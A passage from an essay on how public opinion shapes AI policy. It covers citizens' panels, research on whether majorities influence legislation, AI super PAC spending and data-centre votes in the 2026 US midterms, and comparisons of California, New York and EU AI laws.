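An elected government may have good reasons to overrule a panel, such as cost or the rights of people who weren't on it. But it should at least have to respond publicly to each recommendation by a fixed date. Otherwise, people who give up their weekends for a panel may be less willing to serve again.

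### Ability and willingness

Mini-publics remove most of the obstacles that Lippmann and Downs described. Belgium paid each of its 60 members €320 and provided meals, child care and hotel rooms for those who lived far away. Members also had much more reason to study than a voter has, because one person has more influence in a group of 60 than among millions. Mini-publics are therefore better evidence of what people can do with this support and influence than of what they will do without them.

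After study and discussion, residents of Cambridge designed workable safety rules and Korean participants doubled their scores on a factual test. These results are strong evidence against the claim that most people could not understand such questions even with help. They are weaker evidence that participants reasoned well, because few organisers test whether participants' answers still depend on the wording of the question, or give experts the same test for comparison.

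The evidence on people's willingness to take part is mixed. Only 7% of the Belgians who got a letter enrolled, but the panel required six days, and a parent or shift worker might have refused whatever the subject. Once the panel had started, only three of the 60 members dropped out, and the fee of about €53 a day was too little to be the main attraction for most people. But these members had already agreed to take part, so the low dropout rate is not evidence of how willing the other 93% were.

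Courts, by contrast, summon jurors whether or not they want to come. A panel on AI that did the same would test ability more fairly, since it would include people with no interest in the subject, but it could not test willingness. To test that, researchers would have to ask for something small, such as an hour at a local library to hear both sides, and count how many people came.

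## How opinion on AI has affected elections and laws

Even a considered public judgement changes nothing unless somebody in power acts on it. Political scientists have tried to measure how often governments do.

### When opinion moves policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) took 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each one happened within four years. They then used one statistical model to compare the influence of people on middle incomes, people at the 90th income percentile and 43 powerful interest groups. The estimated effect was 0.76 for people at the 90th percentile and 0.56 for the interest groups. For people on middle incomes it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Gilens and Page also found a bias toward the status quo, as even changes that about 80% of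 the public wanted happened only about 43% of the time.

*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, reexamines the same data. Majorities of the rich and of the middle class agreed on nine policies in ten. They disagreed on 185 policies, of which the middle class got its way on 87 (47%) and the rich on the rest (53%), according to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*. That gap could easily be due to chance.

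Gilens answers such critics that getting what you want is different from having influence. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, a reply to an earlier critique by the political scientist Peter Enns, he accepts that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but says this may be only because richer people want the same thing.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that the data cannot show who is steering. Gilens had tried to separate the groups by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than ten points. These invented figures show what can go wrong:

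| Kind of policy | Support among the rich | Support among the poor | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| More popular with the rich | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| More popular with the rich | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| More popular with the poor | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| More popular with the poor | 50% | 70% | 30% |

The poor seem to have no influence, because governments adopt 30% of policies on average whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support them. One explanation is that only the rich have influence, and each 20-point rise in their support makes a policy ten points more likely to pass. But the figures fit exactly as well if both groups have equal influence and something else, such as business lobbying, makes policies of the first kind ten points more likely to pass.

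The statistician Andrew Gelman suggested to Enns that if a policy has a better chance when the affluent like it more, that sounds close to what Gilens had said all along (*Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?*, 2026). Enns replied that any such advantage would work by a completely different mechanism. He also points out that the "affluent" in these data are not extremely rich. The 90th percentile was a family income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. The data therefore can't test the influence of billionaires.

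Enns thinks the best anyone can do with these data is to treat the public as one group. When he did, public support and the positions of business groups both predicted policy, and public support did so at least as well. This is only a correlation, but it is enough to reject the popular summary of Gilens and Page, that the public has no influence.

Public opinion has some influence on governments, but they can still often ignore the majority. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time, and cites earlier work in which actual policies matched it only about half the time, no better than chance. A 2012 study of American states by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found a closer match on issues that people care about. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* restates that finding and adds that states are more likely to align their policies with majority opinion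 when the majority is large.

In 2026, large majorities of Americans supported more regulation of AI, but before the midterm elections few voters ranked AI among their top issues.

### What the money bought

Two opposing groups spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and has money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

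Technology investors also gave far more to campaigns that were not specifically about AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Some of that money went to Leading the Future, so the totals overlap. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

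The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent opposing him. One race can't show that the spending against him caused his loss.

Leading the Future won but lost support from donors. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman, who had already given $25 million, dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Five days before the vote, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

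Win counts are a poor measure of what the money achieved. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, though this probably covers a different set of races. In South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points, committees linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the report, backing the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost.

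Campaign spending also did not determine what the winners said about AI. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails" and said that AI "could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids."

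### What voters decided on 3 November

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of them had campaigned against technology companies. Jon Ossoff, re-elected to the Senate in Georgia, said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." Most candidates talked about data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's campaign attacked the Republican senator Jon Husted for voting to give data-centre developers tax breaks, and Brown won.

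In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", then announced during the campaign that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. A campaign group found that the state was still issuing some. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only", promised a real moratorium and beat him (Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Abbott's reversal is good evidence that politicians were responding to opinion on data centres before anyone voted. The continued permits are a reason to check whether politicians follow through on such announcements.

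In an NBC exit poll that Nazzaro and Frazin cite, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The exit poll let people call any number of issues important, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the polls in which only 6% put AI among their top two issues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that when CBS asked voters in a similar way, about nine in ten named corruption and the cost of living as major factors. It also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

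It is harder to say whether AI changed who won. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers report that 48% of people who opposed local data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Even so, some voters may have turned against Trump over prices or the war with Iran, and then against data centres because he promoted them. *CBS News exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* calls the vote "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Most of the people who credited AI with the result, such as Public First's co-founder Brad Carson, run groups that campaign on AI. A better test would compare Republicans in similar districts who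 took different positions on data centres.

Voters also decided some questions about data centres directly, passing 40 of the 41 ballot measures that Talking Points Memo counted. These included a ban on construction in Ohio and a 180-day halt in Maine, though one of the 40, in Kansas, restricted a type of battery storage instead. Opinion and law match exactly in these cases because people voted on the rules themselves. However, the places that held these votes were probably more hostile to data centres than average, and the measures give little guidance on how to regulate AI. When the survey researchers asked people in their own words why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment and only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

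### Majorities and the laws they got

The sharpest legal dispute is over whether Congress should ban states from making their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Opponents of such a ban later cited a poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, in which voters opposed it by about three to one. The Senate's vote matched those voters' views, but state officials of both parties had also lobbied against the moratorium, so it is weak evidence that public opinion persuaded senators. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

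The difficulty of passing federal laws helps both sides of this dispute. States keep their powers unless Congress acts, which favoured the majority here. But a federal safety law also needs Congress to act. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt said after the midterms. The president can also veto a bill. A company that wants no federal law therefore needs to stop a bill at only one of these stages.

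On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The midterms were five weeks away, so public worry about AI may have contributed to the agreement. But the accord is not legally binding, and majorities of voters in both parties had favoured mandatory safety standards in AI Policy Institute polling.

Pollsters can describe the same state bill in very different ways. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Between 59% and 70% of Californians supported it in the AI Policy Institute's polls, but 28% did in a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The Chamber's question warned of heavy fines for small start-ups and of jobs leaving the state. A legislator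 who relied on either side's polling would have got an answer largely shaped by the wording. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Another California bill, SB 813, would be hard to capture in any question a pollster is likely to ask. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given developers who obtained a certificate some protection from lawsuits over injury and property damage. Someone who tells a pollster that AI needs safety testing might welcome the inspections but hate the protection from lawsuits, or might object to private inspectors doing the work of public ones. "Do you support independent safety checks?" and "Should AI companies get protection from lawsuits?" would both be accurate questions about the bill, but they would probably produce opposite majorities.

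### What a majority leaves undecided

A legislator who accepts that most people want "regulation" still has to decide which systems a law covers, what companies must do, who checks and what happens if they disobey. These are some of the choices in three laws:

| Choice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training that brings a model under the strictest rules | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
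| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | For developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots: €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

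Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It does not require models to pass a government test before release, so it only partly meets the demand for mandatory testing. None of the three laws limits the pace of development, so they do not directly address the concern of Americans who think AI is developing too fast.

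For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models would be €600 million, while the maximum in California would be $1 million per violation. Both laws could accurately be called regulation with penalties, and most poll questions do not distinguish between them.

Ordinary citizens can have useful views on some of these choices, such as whether a fine should hurt a large company and how much delay to accept for safety, because these are questions of values. How many operations make a model dangerous is mainly a technical question, and the tenfold difference between the American and European thresholds suggests that specialists have not settled it. The threshold also needs revising as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing, so a figure fixed by popular vote could soon be out of date.

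Public opinion gives even less guidance on who should enforce the rules. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that voters were split over who should regulate AI. A majority for regulation may therefore include people who want Congress to do it, people who trust only their own state, and people who would leave much of it to the companies. Advocates of a single federal law and advocates of state laws can both claim to speak for that majority. Waiting for it to agree on an enforcer could delay legislation for a long time.

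### A law that came before the demand

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, before most people had used a chatbot and before AI had been a deciding issue in any national election. The Commission had consulted the public on its plans in 2020 and received 1,215 responses, about a third of them from individuals. Most respondents saw gaps in existing law or wanted new legislation. But they had chosen to respond, and 1,215 responses are very few for a union of some 450 million people.

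Negotiators added the EU AI Act's rules for the most powerful general models after ChatGPT appeared, and settled the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations in December 2023. Officials, governments and members of the European Parliament worked out the details while companies lobbied them. A single opponent also has fewer chances to stop a bill in the EU than in the United States. No single government could veto the Act, and the EU has no equivalent of the American president's veto.

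The EU AI Act is evidence that a government can write a detailed AI law without strong public demand. Hardly any Europeans knew the details, so the Act is poor evidence that they consented to them. Americans in 2026 had made their general wishes about AI much clearer, but the US had far less federal law on it.

### Whether officials should lead or follow

The Anglo-Irish politician Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement, and betrayed them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. On this view, an official who has read the evidence on AI should vote for a law that works, even if most voters prefer something else. Burke's argument fits AI in some ways, because the details are technical, poll results depend on how questions are worded, and voters will not be able to correct some mistakes afterwards.

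In *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), the pollster George Gallup and Saul Rae argued that polls let the public speak between elections, when politicians would otherwise hear only from organised interests. The argument also applies to AI, because companies with billions at stake employ lobbyists all year round. An official who promises to use her own judgement may in practice adopt the views of those lobbyists.

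Most of the choices in a statute have no majority opinion for officials to follow. But on many other questions, such as whether safety rules should be mandatory, the majority is clear and has lasted, and an official who ignores it needs a good reason. A task force of the American pollsters' professional association (AAPOR, 2013) took a position between Burke's and Gallup's, holding that leaders are better off knowing where the public stands and should explain themselves when they go against it.

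Newsom did roughly that when he vetoed SB 1047. He published a letter objecting that the bill singled out the largest models even if no one used them for anything risky, and said he would work on another law. Wiener and other supporters of the bill could dispute those reasons in public, and they had a new bill on his desk within a year. Abbott instead followed public opinion and promised Texans to stop issuing permits, but his own agencies did not fully keep that promise.
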